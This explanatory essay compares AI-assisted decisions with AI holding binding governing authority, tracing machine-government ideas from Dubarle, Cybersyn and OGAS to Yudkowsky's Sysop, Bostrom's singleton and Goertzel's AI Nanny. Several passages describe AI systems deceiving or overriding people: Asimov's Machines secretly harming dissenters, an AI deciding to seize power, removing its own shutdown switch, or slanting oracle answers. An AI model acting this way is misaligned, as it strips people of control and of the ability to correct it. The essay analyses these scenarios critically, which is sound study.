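# AI systems as governing authorities: scenarios for AGI and superintelligence, and how they differ from AI-assisted decisions today

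## Assisting a decision and holding authority over it

An AI system holds governing authority when its outputs bind people and no official has to decide the matter again. It might settle who pays a tax, who receives a benefit or how much water a farm may pump. Governments already use AI to score applications, forecast demand and draft text, but the legal power to decide generally stays with a person or an elected body. Separately, writers since the late 1940s have asked what would happen if machines held that power themselves. They have imagined people deliberately granting machines power, machines seizing it, and people gradually ceasing to decide without anyone having chosen that outcome.

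### The terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work for which people use perception, language or reasoning. Most of these systems are built around a model, a program that turns data into an output such as a forecast or text. An AI agent also takes actions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the oil company ExxonMobil, defines an agent as a computer system that perceives its environment, reasons, plans and acts toward a goal.

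Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about how to tell when a system qualifies. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures systems against human cognition, which it divides into broad abilities such as general knowledge and narrower ones such as induction. A score of 100 percent means AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews other schemes, including one from 2023 by Morris and colleagues that considers only what a system can do, not how it does it, and does not require a body. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that any such test is weak because the party claiming success picks the tasks. It also notes that performance-based definitions leave out autonomy, so a system could pass every test and still act only when asked.

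A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Alignment means that a system's aims and conduct match what the people it serves intend. Corrigibility, a related property, means that people can correct the system, change its goals or shut it down.

These terms all describe the system itself, but authority depends on what laws and institutions do with the system's output, so it needs its own vocabulary. Decision support is AI output that informs a decision which a person has the authority and the practical ability to make differently. Authority alone is not enough, since an official who signs four hundred recommendations in a morning may refuse any of them but has little practical ability to do so. An automated decision, such as a speeding fine issued from camera and database records, takes effect under rules that people set, without a person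 judging the individual case. Delegated authority is power to make binding decisions, given by a body that can limit it and take it back. Legislatures routinely delegate authority this way to central banks and regulators. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that such delegation works because the body that grants the power can monitor its agent, assess the results and revoke the grant.

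### One drought, four arrangements

Suppose a river basin yields 100 units of water in an ordinary year. Farms take 60, a city takes 30, and 10 stay in the river for the fish. Then a dry winter reduces the yield.

In the mildest arrangement, a model forecasts a supply of 70 units for the coming year, and a human water board debates whose supply to cut and by how much. The board can distrust the forecast, commission another model or take a chance on rain. Researchers have already done plenty of work of this sort on water. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) describes neural networks that, combined with other statistical methods, forecast demand and help planners allocate supplies. In Jordan, utilities earn nothing from about half of the water they produce because of leaks, theft and inaccurate meters. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation*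 (2026) tests AI agents on a zone of Amman's network with 1,164 junctions. The software detects anomalies and reports on the state of the network in under two minutes. The paper presents it as monitoring and decision support.

A more capable or more trusted system might also recommend the shares, with 35 units for the farms, 25 for the city and 10 for the river. An official who reads and signs the recommendation has legally made the decision. How much control the official actually has over it depends largely on whether they have the time, knowledge and political cover to choose different numbers.

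Management of the Colorado River, which supplies more than 40 million people, shows how closely a rule can bind officials' decisions to a model's output. The models used are hydrological, and no AI holds authority. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) require officials to choose one of three operating ranges using a projection, made each August, of Lake Powell's level on October 1. If the projected level is 3,565 feet or higher, staff test a yearly release of 8.23 million acre-feet in the model (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic meters), followed if necessary by 8.0 and 7.5 million, and adopt the first that keeps the lake at 3,510 feet or above. For 2027, the projection put the lake in the lowest range, with an expected release of between 6.0 and 7.0 million acre-feet, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's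 *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

The guidelines reserve full legal authority to the Secretary of the Interior, who can depart from them in extraordinary circumstances and can modify or replace them, even though the process looks partly automated. People also set the most painful cut, 1.25 million acre-feet a year for Arizona, California and Nevada. They wrote it into the guidelines for both years rather than having a model calculate it each year.

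A statute could let the system's numbers take effect automatically. A farmer could then receive notice that the farm's water share is cut by two fifths from midnight, without anyone at the water board having looked at that farm. A farmer who thought the number was wrong could appeal to a panel of people, who would have the power to overturn the number.

California came close to this in 2021 and 2022, using a spreadsheet rather than an AI system. An emergency regulation for the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta watershed authorized a senior official to use a set method that compared estimated supply with estimated demand to identify, in order of seniority, the water rights for which no water was available. In August 2021 the state's water board mailed orders to about 6,000 holders of nearly 17,000 rights and claims. Recipients had to follow an email list or a web page to learn whether they could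 keep pumping. A year later, the board used the method's output to cut off most rights acquired after 1914 and many older ones, effective the next day. This was legally a human decision because an official had to weigh certain listed information before ordering a cut, though a farmer reading the web page might not have realized that.

In the California State Water Resources Control Board's *Order WR 2023-0065-EXEC* (2023), the board's executive director denied two local water agencies' requests for reconsideration. Because the regulation authorized the method behind the decision, the only factual questions open on appeal were whether the official had used it, or a comparable tool, and had considered the required information. A complaint that the method was faulty was in effect a complaint about the regulation, which this kind of petition could not challenge. The director answered the agencies'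 objections anyway, including one that the method ignored water saved by a pilot program on farmland. The program saved 3,300 to 5,500 acre-feet, though its organizers had hoped for 22,000. Even so, the legal reasoning implies that when a machine decides and people hear appeals, the right of appeal protects against a bad tool only if those people may examine the tool.

The most extreme arrangement removes both the panel and the lawmakers who wrote the statute. The system decides that orchards, which die without water, should rank above annual crops, and it applies the new ranking to every farm in the basin. If a wheat grower objects, the objection goes to the same system. Constitutions commonly divide these jobs among a legislature, an agency and a court so that each can correct the others, but here one system does all three. People may have kept a legal right to abolish the arrangement,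 but they may no longer be able to use it.

| Arrangement | Who settles the shares | Remit of the system | Can people check its reasons? | Can people take the power back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The water board | One estimate | Yes, against river gauges and rival models | The system has no power to take back |
| Signed recommendation | An official, on the system's advice | One year's shares | Yes, given time and staff | The official can refuse to sign |
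| Binding shares under a statute | The system, subject to appeal | Shares, under rules that people wrote | Case by case; the method only if the panel may examine it | The legislature can amend or repeal the statute |
| Full authority | The system | Rules, cases and appeals | Only if it gives reasons that people can follow | Perhaps in law, doubtfully in practice |

### Breadth, checkability and reversibility

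The breadth of a system's remit depends as much on its functions as on its subjects. A system that deals only with water still has a broad remit if it writes the rules for dividing the water, applies them, and hears the complaints. Its decisions are also likely to affect other fields. If Lake Powell falls below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity, so whoever controls releases from the lake is also making energy policy. Similarly, a city's share of a river limits how many houses it can build. A legislature that means to hand over only water policy may therefore hand over parts of energy and housing policy too.

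A system is checkable if people can follow its reasons and test them. California's spreadsheet was easy to check because the board published its data sources and computing steps. By June 2022 the board had issued seven revisions, many of them in response to comments from water users. The two agencies lost, but they could argue about whether tidal water in the Delta counts as supply because they could see that the method left it out. A neural network trained on the same records might forecast better but offer no steps to dispute. Some laws require human review, meaning that a person can understand, correct or overrule an AI system's output. This review is only as good as the reviewer's understanding of the matter, which is why Rost regards a very wide gap in ability between a system and its overseers as a threat to oversight.

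Reversibility covers both undoing a decision and withdrawing the power to make decisions. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the first by comparing an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where an engineer can restore the old version, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process, where nobody can undo the effects. Water decisions can also be irreversible, since an orchard that has died from lack of water won't recover if its owner wins an appeal. The power to make decisions can be withdrawn by letting it expire or by revoking it. California's emergency regulations lapse after at most a year unless the board renews them, and the board rescinded its orders in April 2023, after heavy rain. The Colorado guidelines cover two years. An expiry date helps only while someone is able to take over the work. If a system has allocated a basin's water for twenty years, the engineers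 who once did it by hand will have retired, and a vote to end the arrangement would leave no one ready to run the basin.

A system that is hard to check can still be easy to drop, such as a secret formula that allocates one reservoir's water for a single season. A system that published clear reasons for every ruling, under a constitution that nobody could amend, would be easy to check but hard to drop.

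### Ability and authority vary separately

How capable a system is and how much power it holds are separate matters, and the people who deploy it strongly influence how much power it has. A village can use a lottery, which has no intelligence, to decide who gets the last turn at an irrigation channel. A superintelligence could be used only to write forecasts that a water board is free to ignore.

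Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's autonomy as separate from its capability. They hold the model, its tools and the user's request fixed, and vary only the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. They define autonomy as the extent to which a designer lets an agent work without its user, which is close to authority but not the same. An agent that works all night on a draft report has plenty of autonomy but makes no binding decisions. The California spreadsheet did nothing until someone opened it, yet it helped to shut off thousands of water rights. More autonomy or more authority for a system means less oversight of it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment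 and Governance* (2025) describes this trade-off for autonomy, which an agent gains only as outside direction becomes rarer or weaker.

Zheng and colleagues turn the same separation into a procedure for companies. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still ask for approval. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a five-level scale, then decide how much to allow it to do on another. The permission scale runs from single tasks requested by a person, through decision support and supervised action, to delegated authority, where people set policies and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them. The company gives one of its own agents, which does data engineering, a lower permission level than its abilities would allow. Even the top level leaves the policies to people, so the scale does not cover the drought system, which writes its own rules.

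The framework partly links the two scales, because an agent's ability limits what reviewers may allow. This makes sense as advice to a prudent firm, but nothing obliges a government to follow it. Zheng and colleagues would put a forecast made with a time-series model alone at the lowest level of ability, fit only for single tasks under full human control, yet a legislature could give that forecast the force of law.

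The strongest models of 2026 work as agents that can plan the steps toward a given goal, operate other software and complete open-ended work. Developers also combine several of them on a single job. Zheng and colleagues place advanced coding agents at the fourth of their five levels of ability, where the fifth is a system that can run an entire operation independently.

AI systems' authority has grown much less than their abilities. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the three lower levels of permission, and no government is known to have let a single AI system make rules, decide cases and judge appeals. Scenarios of machine government therefore remain hypothetical mainly in their legal and institutional details. They involve a grant of power that nobody has yet made, to systems whose abilities are much easier to picture than they were a few years ago.

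A title can make a grant of authority to an AI system look nearer than it is. Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, reported for Albania's public broadcaster on November 17 that "Minister Diella", an AI system, had presented a new model for centralized public purchasing. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account of the event, Prime Minister Edi Rama stressed that technology would support every step of the process while decision-making stayed human. By that description, Diella provides decision support despite its title. In the same speech, however, Rama said that Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. The description will hold if officials keep reading the bids and sometimes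 choose differently, but if they come to sign whatever they receive, the process will be closer to automated decision-making.

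## Proposals and projects for machine government, 1948 to 1973

The idea of a machine that governs is about as old as the electronic computer. In October 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. Two months later Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with an interest in logic, reviewed it in the French newspaper *Le Monde* under the headline "Toward the governing machine". Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any true computers existed at the time, and none in France.

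### Dubarle's machine and Wiener's reply

Dubarle began with devices that engineers had already built or thought feasible, such as an anti-aircraft predictor, a machine to run a postal check office and a chess player. Each took in data, worked on a set problem and produced either knowledge or a decision. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the whole review.

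Dubarle then imagined two larger machines. The first would support decisions by collecting information on production and markets and working out how the situation would probably develop, given people's average psychology and the measures a government could take. The second would be a state apparatus covering the entire system of political decisions, perhaps for a single world government. Wiener's English translation replaces the measures a government could take with measurable quantities, so English readers saw Dubarle's tool for comparing policies described as a forecasting machine.

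Human affairs yield only probabilities, but Dubarle didn't think this ruled out the larger machine, since the anti-aircraft predictor already worked with probabilities. He then borrowed from game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. He compared government to a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every field and the only one coordinating all the partial decisions. Everyone else would have to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state would need no violence to enforce that choice. For instance, the state might foresee that a manufacturer would defy the plan, and arrange credit and supplies so that defiance meant bankruptcy.

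Dubarle doubted that anyone would build this soon. The volume of data was a serious obstacle, and predictions about people are unstable because people react to events and so change the rules of the game. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. Dubarle saw only two ways to make predictions stable. Either most players would stay unaware of the game while informed players exploited them, or they would willingly leave the decisions to one or a few privileged players. He feared a world state that relied on deliberate injustice to give the masses "statistical happiness". Triclot reports that by 1950 Dubarle had played the idea down, writing in the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist.

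Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) and called it penetrating. He thought the machine itself was far too crude to take control of humanity. He mainly feared that a person or group might use it to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders might also govern without the machine, using techniques as narrow as if a machine had devised them. Wiener thought policy staffs on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something like this with game-theory methods.

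Wiener also worried that a decision-making machine could cause harm even if nobody had bad intentions. A machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, as in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, where a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn may make decisions that its owners would not have made or could not accept. Wiener therefore wanted people to examine the principles on which a machine acts before letting it decide their conduct. This second worry is close to what researchers now call alignment, while his first was about who controls the machine.

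### Asimov's advisers

In Isaac Asimov's short story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), engineers have solved the problem behind the second fear. In the mid-twenty-first century, four Machines, one for each region of the world, calculate how the economy should run. Formally, they only advise human executives, who carry out the advice under a human World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley. Engineers developed the Machines through about ten rounds of design, in which each electronic brain helped to calculate a more complex successor, and no person can now check the Machines' work.

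Byerley notices small faults. A steel company has produced too much, a canal is behind schedule, and a food plant is laying off workers. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are ignoring the advice in the businesses they run, and he wants to outlaw the movement. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him that this resistance cannot succeed. Whenever an executive departs from the advice, the Machine uses the departure as data in its next calculation and adjusts its later advice to compensate.

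Calvin concludes that the Machines are causing the faults on purpose. The faults make the movement's members lose their positions but do little damage to anyone else. The Machines must not harm people. They have extended this rule to humanity as a whole, and they judge that humanity would suffer without them. They do not explain themselves because they judge that the explanation would also do harm.

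Every executive in the story is legally free to refuse the Machines' advice, so formally the Machines provide decision support. But an executive who refuses may lose their career, and the refusal won't change the course of the economy. More time and staff would not give the executives back control, because the system already accounts for whatever they decide. As in Dubarle's review, authority comes from foresight and needs neither police nor a statute. Byerley finds the situation horrible, while Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful. They disagree about whether people who are well looked after have lost anything by no longer making the decisions.

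### The Soviet networks

The Soviet Union made the largest attempt to put a computer system at the center of an economy. In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a pseudoscience, but after Stalin's death scientists adopted it as a symbol of reform. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how economists came to treat the whole economy as a system of control loops that planners could tune by managing its information flows.

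Anatoly Kitov, a Soviet colonel who specialized in military computing, proposed a chain of underground computer centers that would serve the armed forces in wartime and solve economic problems in peacetime. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the military did not want civilian work on its machines. In 1962 Aleksandr Kharkevich, an engineer who studied communications, proposed a single national system to carry all kinds of information, including computer data. His plan covered how information would travel but did not specify who would act on it.

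Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, had the most ambitious plan. His All-State Automated System (OGAS, from its Russian initials) was to manage the information flows of the whole planned economy. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, Glushkov's 1962 proposal called for one center in Moscow, several hundred regional centers in major cities and up to 20,000 local ones in factories and other enterprises. The network would build on telephone lines and become fully operational after 30 years.

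Soviet plans for computerized economic planning were more modest than their supporters often suggested when they spoke as if machines would run the economy. Aksel Berg, the admiral who chaired the Academy of Sciences' cybernetics council, said in 1962 that such systems would "solve the problem of continuous optimal planning and control". But by Gerovitch's account, the computer centers that Soviet scientists proposed in a 1961 volume, *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, would process economic data and suggest improvements. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that under OGAS, the state plan would still settle economic decisions, with computer models to speed the work. OGAS was therefore designed as decision support on a very large scale, though planners who depended on calculations from thousands of sites might have found it hard to reject the result.

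Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling body, on October 1, 1970. The meeting, described in Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016), took place in Stalin's former office in the Kremlin. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the plan, and the Politburo approved only a reduced program of computer systems, without the national network to connect them.

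Historians explain the failure in somewhat different ways. *Baltic Worlds* mainly blames officials who saw computerized planning as a threat to their position. They rarely had to reject it outright, because repeated review, revision and reorganization slowed it to a halt. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames competition among self-interested institutions, and contrasts it with the well-managed subsidies and collaboration behind ARPANET, the American network that preceded the internet. One exchange from the mid-1960s fits both explanations. When economists asked the Ministry of Defense to open its network to civilian use, the ministry replied that it was getting all the money it asked for, that the economists were getting none, and that neither would get any if they cooperated.

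Equipment was also short. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which the government founded in 1963 to develop the national system, received its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two computers. But better machines would not have settled the political question, because even a system that only advises can shift power among the people around it. A ministry that must report its true stocks and output to Moscow loses some of its freedom to bargain over the plan.

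### Alarm in Washington

American intelligence analysts mistook the enthusiasts' rhetoric for government policy. The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and on October 15, 1962, the branch's head, John Ford, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of the defense secretary. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk. Five days later, during the missile crisis, the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger Jr. warned Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have "self-teaching computers" managing whole industries. He wrote that "we are finished" if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics.

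President Kennedy then had his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, convene a panel of experts. The economist Kenneth Arrow saw nothing in Soviet mathematical planning beyond what American corporations were already doing, and noted that nobody had worked out how to use the mass of data the Soviets collected. Herbert Simon, an AI researcher who took part in the panel's work, recalled that it had judged the CIA's report "a fairy story". Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, and the only modern automated plant he could find was one that bottled champagne. The CIA continued its warnings, and in 1966 it identified 350 computer centers that might become nodes in the Soviet government's "nervous system", although most such centers had a single machine and no link to any network.

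### Chile's Cybersyn

Chile's Project Cybersyn, which ran from 1971 to 1973, got further on much less equipment. Salvador Allende's socialist government had nationalized many companies and had trouble keeping track of them. Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development agency, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design a system for running them. The design had four parts:

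- **A telex network.** Telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone-type lines, connected state enterprises with Santiago. Factories reported figures such as output, stocks of raw materials and worker absences.
- **Statistical software, called Cyberstride.** A program on a mainframe computer compared each new figure with its past values and estimated whether a change was a passing fluctuation or the start of a trend. A warning went first to the factory concerned. If managers there did not solve the problem within an agreed time, the warning passed to the next level up.
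- **An economic simulator, called CHECO.** Planners were meant to try out policies on a model of the Chilean economy before adopting them. It remained experimental.
- **An operations room.** Seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests faced screens of charts and warnings. Designers prepared many of the displays by hand as slides. The room was a prototype, and officials never used it to run the economy day to day.

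The design automatically passed unsolved problems up the hierarchy, which determined who had to deal with them but left the solutions to those people. Beer meant the delay before a problem moved up to protect the factories' independence, because it gave the people closest to the problem a chance to fix it before higher officials heard of it. Critics in Britain and Chile worried that a government could use the same channels to watch and direct workers from the center, which is Wiener's first fear applied to a working system.

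The main test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where trucks and fuel were available and which factories were running out of materials. They sent instructions back over the same lines. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day, and people read them and decided where the trucks should go.

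Accounts differ on how much the project helped the government during the strike. Beer later wrote that a senior minister had told him the government would have collapsed without the project's tools. The historian Eden Medina, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), also credits the telex network with helping the government withstand the strike, but finds that the more sophisticated parts of the system contributed little to managing the economy. The strike ended in early November, after Allende had brought military officers into the cabinet, so the network alone did not end it. Fast communication between people helped in the crisis, but the forecasting software and the operations room were still largely untested when the military coup of September 11, 1973, ended the project.

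### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

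The step from one better machine to an explosion is the most open to dispute. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never reaches 20. If each redesign instead adds more than the last, the total grows without limit. Good's definition makes the machine a better designer than any person, but it does not settle which pattern holds. That depends on whether the machines' design skill grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and perhaps on how quickly anyone can build and test new hardware.

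Good wrote only about the machine's ability and gave it no office or legal powers. Later writers who based scenarios of machine rule on his argument had to explain how ability turns into authority. But his proviso about docility already raises a problem of authority, because he expected the machine itself to explain how people could keep control of it. They would have to judge an explanation from a machine that, by definition, reasons far better than they do.

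## Superintelligence as a ruler or an adviser, 2001 to 2019

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, proposed a governing role for the kind of machine Good had imagined. Over the next two decades he and others described superintelligent systems that would police the solar system, carry out humanity's considered wishes, guard people for a fixed term, or only answer questions. Critics doubted that any single system would ever be in a position to do these things.

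### An operating system for the solar system

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to design an AI that would help people and not harm them, however much it improved itself. He expected a self-improving AI to surpass human ability, much as Good had argued. If it was benevolent, it would then have to decide whether to take power. Yudkowsky thought it would probably choose to become the "Sysop" (short for system operator), a single operating system underlying all the matter in the solar system.

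The Sysop would leave most decisions to individuals. In Yudkowsky's sketch, each of the six billion people then alive could move their mind onto a computer and receive an equal share of the solar system, or stay on Earth. Owners could do anything with their matter except harm someone. If an owner tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at someone's house, the command would fail. The Sysop would also stop anyone from creating a conscious being in order to abuse it. Because digital people could copy themselves in seconds, Yudkowsky suggested requiring anyone who created a person to give that person enough matter and computing power to live on.

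Yudkowsky's case for a single system starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives peacefully in many independent digital communities. He doubted the peace would last. Suppose powerful AIs appear one after another, and each has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor. After a hundred, the chance that at least one aggressor has appeared is about 63 percent. If attack is easier than defense, the aggressor conquers everyone it can reach. If defense is easier, the ruler of a closed community can torture its inhabitants and nobody outside can intervene. A Sysop beneath every community would prevent both outcomes. But the first system might itself be the aggressor, leaving no independent power to resist it.

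In Yudkowsky's account, the AI, rather than its programmers, would decide whether it should take charge as a Sysop. He treated this as a question about consequences, which the AI would answer from its values and the facts. If no single entity can be trusted with power, a benevolent AI would discover this and leave many civilizations independent. Yudkowsky accepted letting the AI judge whether it should rule because he thought that the tendency to abuse power had evolved in humans and that a designed mind need not share it. He acknowledged that his verdict depended entirely on that claim.

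People could stop the system only early on. Yudkowsky proposed counting the improvements an AI makes to itself without a programmer's approval. An AI that normally made 1,000 improvements a day, for example, would stop improving itself and call for help at 50,000 unapproved improvements, and shut down at 51,000. A more advanced AI would notice such a switch and might remove it, so the safeguard would then work only if the AI agreed with the reasons for it. Yudkowsky described no procedure for people to dismiss a Sysop once it was running.

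### Whose wishes would count

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) asked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* who should set a superintelligence's aims. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. If Fred is handed box A, he gets the box he asked for but not the diamond he wants. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

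The proposal extends this to everyone alive. The AI would model each person and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the person they wish to be. It would account for how people would influence one another as they matured together, and would act only where the results agreed. Yudkowsky named three things that weaken an estimate: "spread", when the AI cannot predict what someone would want; "muddle", when the person's wishes contradict each other; and "distance", when the present person would struggle to understand the result. A firm preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

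Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that some of them belonged to a later stage, and he added a note calling the essay obsolete. He had come to see the extrapolation mainly as a starting procedure. It would first work out what people would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and do no harm.

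In a drought, a farmer might demand a full share of water because she believes the reservoir will refill. If she would accept less after seeing the forecast, the AI would count that wish instead. The case is harder if she studies the forecast and still refuses. Yudkowsky wrote that between humans her refusal should settle the matter, since people are too fond of running others' lives "for their own good". But he allowed a superintelligence to override a decision that the person's future self would predictably regard with horror. The farmer then has no way to show that the AI has misjudged her, because it discounts her protest based on its model of a wiser farmer. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

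Under this plan the programmers could abandon the project but not steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts with different starting rules, because a team that tried many more would be choosing the result it liked. After the last decision, the programmers would have no further special role.

He refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, although he saw that if 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they could vote to exclude the other 20 percent. To explain why, he imagined programmers from al-Qaeda who sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. He would advise them not to build in their own morality, so he felt bound by the same advice. He also guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. Giving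 each individual their own wish would avoid majority rule, but he thought it would permanently fix the programmers' rules for how individuals interact, whereas a collective procedure could still choose individualism later. His argument treats rival programmers equally, but it leaves a minority with only the Last Judge to protect it.

### One agency at the top, permanently or for 200 years

The Sysop is one kind of what the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005; published in a journal in 2006) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would qualify. A moral code could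 also be a singleton if everyone followed it and enforced it on one another.

The definition covers only the top of the order and does not specify how much freedom people have underneath. A machine singleton might only guarantee security, and the people living under it might hardly notice it. In an earlier mailing-list post, Bostrom pointed out that the hypothesis leaves the singleton's goals open, and one possible goal would be to let everyone pursue their own ends without coercion.

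All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Two states in an arms race may both prefer to stop, but neither can safely stop first. An agency above both of them could make them stop together. Bostrom weighed this benefit against the risk of putting "all the eggs in one basket". When a single country adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, other countries can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A bad singleton would have none of these correctives, and surveillance and mind control might make it permanently stable. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

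In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued for a temporary AI ruler. He argued that technology lets small groups do ever more damage with less money and skill, and that governments are too slow to keep up. He also thought nobody knew how to build an AI that would stay benevolent while improving itself without limit. He therefore proposed a system perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out what kind of superintelligence they wanted.

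The designers would give the Nanny preset goals of ending disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to consider thoughtful suggestions that it had misread its instructions. Within 200 years, a figure that Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI rather than to a human government.

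The other restraints also leave the decisions to the Nanny. It would predict what a majority would oppose, with no vote required, and judge whether a complaint about its goals had merit. Goertzel admitted that it might also misread the instruction to be open-minded, and that its builders might then be unable to correct it. He thought it could be installed either through cooperation among the most powerful governments or by one party acting without asking anyone else. He defended the Nanny as risky but, in his view, less risky than unguarded technological progress.

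A year later, Goertzel's abstract for *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) included a version that would hold off superintelligence forever, making the Nanny permanent rather than temporary. The plan also depends on the Nanny being much easier to build safely than an unlimited benevolent AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this, arguing, according to GreaterWrong's *nanny ai*, that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the same problems. Goertzel had a reasonable reply on one of these problems, since a system that barely modifies itself does not need to keep its goals stable through radical changes. But its designers would still have to specify those goals correctly before giving it control of the world's robots.

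### Advisers that steer the people who ask

A superintelligence that only gives advice seems to avoid the problem of authority. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared four kinds of system: oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle answers questions, so a water board might ask it how much water the river will supply. A genie takes a command, such as to cut the basin's water use to 70 units, finds a way to carry it out, and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate, such as keeping the basin healthy, and acts on it without waiting for orders. A tool is software without goals of its own, like a route planner.

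Bostrom agreed that an oracle has real safety advantages, since people can keep it on an isolated computer, give it a single text channel and ignore what it prints, but he thought these did not prove it the safest choice. People consult a superintelligent oracle because they cannot work out the answer themselves, so they usually cannot tell a good answer from a slanted one either. If the system has any aim that the answer could further, it can choose the answer for its effects, and people bring about those effects when they act on it.

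This can happen without malice. Suppose designers reward an oracle for accurate predictions, and a finance ministry asks it whether a bank will survive the month. If the ministry publishes a prediction that the bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. An oracle that has learned to maximize its score could come to favor self-fulfilling predictions, even while the ministry keeps its full legal authority.

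An honest oracle creates a different danger, because it serves whoever controls it. A general could ask how to disable every rival's defenses, and a truthful answer would give him a decisive advantage. A sovereign takes no orders once it is running, so nobody can hijack it in this way, and its designers could build in protections for people outside the project. But they would have to get its aims right the first time, and they could not confine it. Bostrom therefore did not rank the oracle clearly above the sovereign. A genie is not an obvious compromise, because if it were told to cut water use, it could take the order literally and ruin the farms. He also had doubts about tools, because a powerful search can find a solution that meets the stated test in a way nobody intended.

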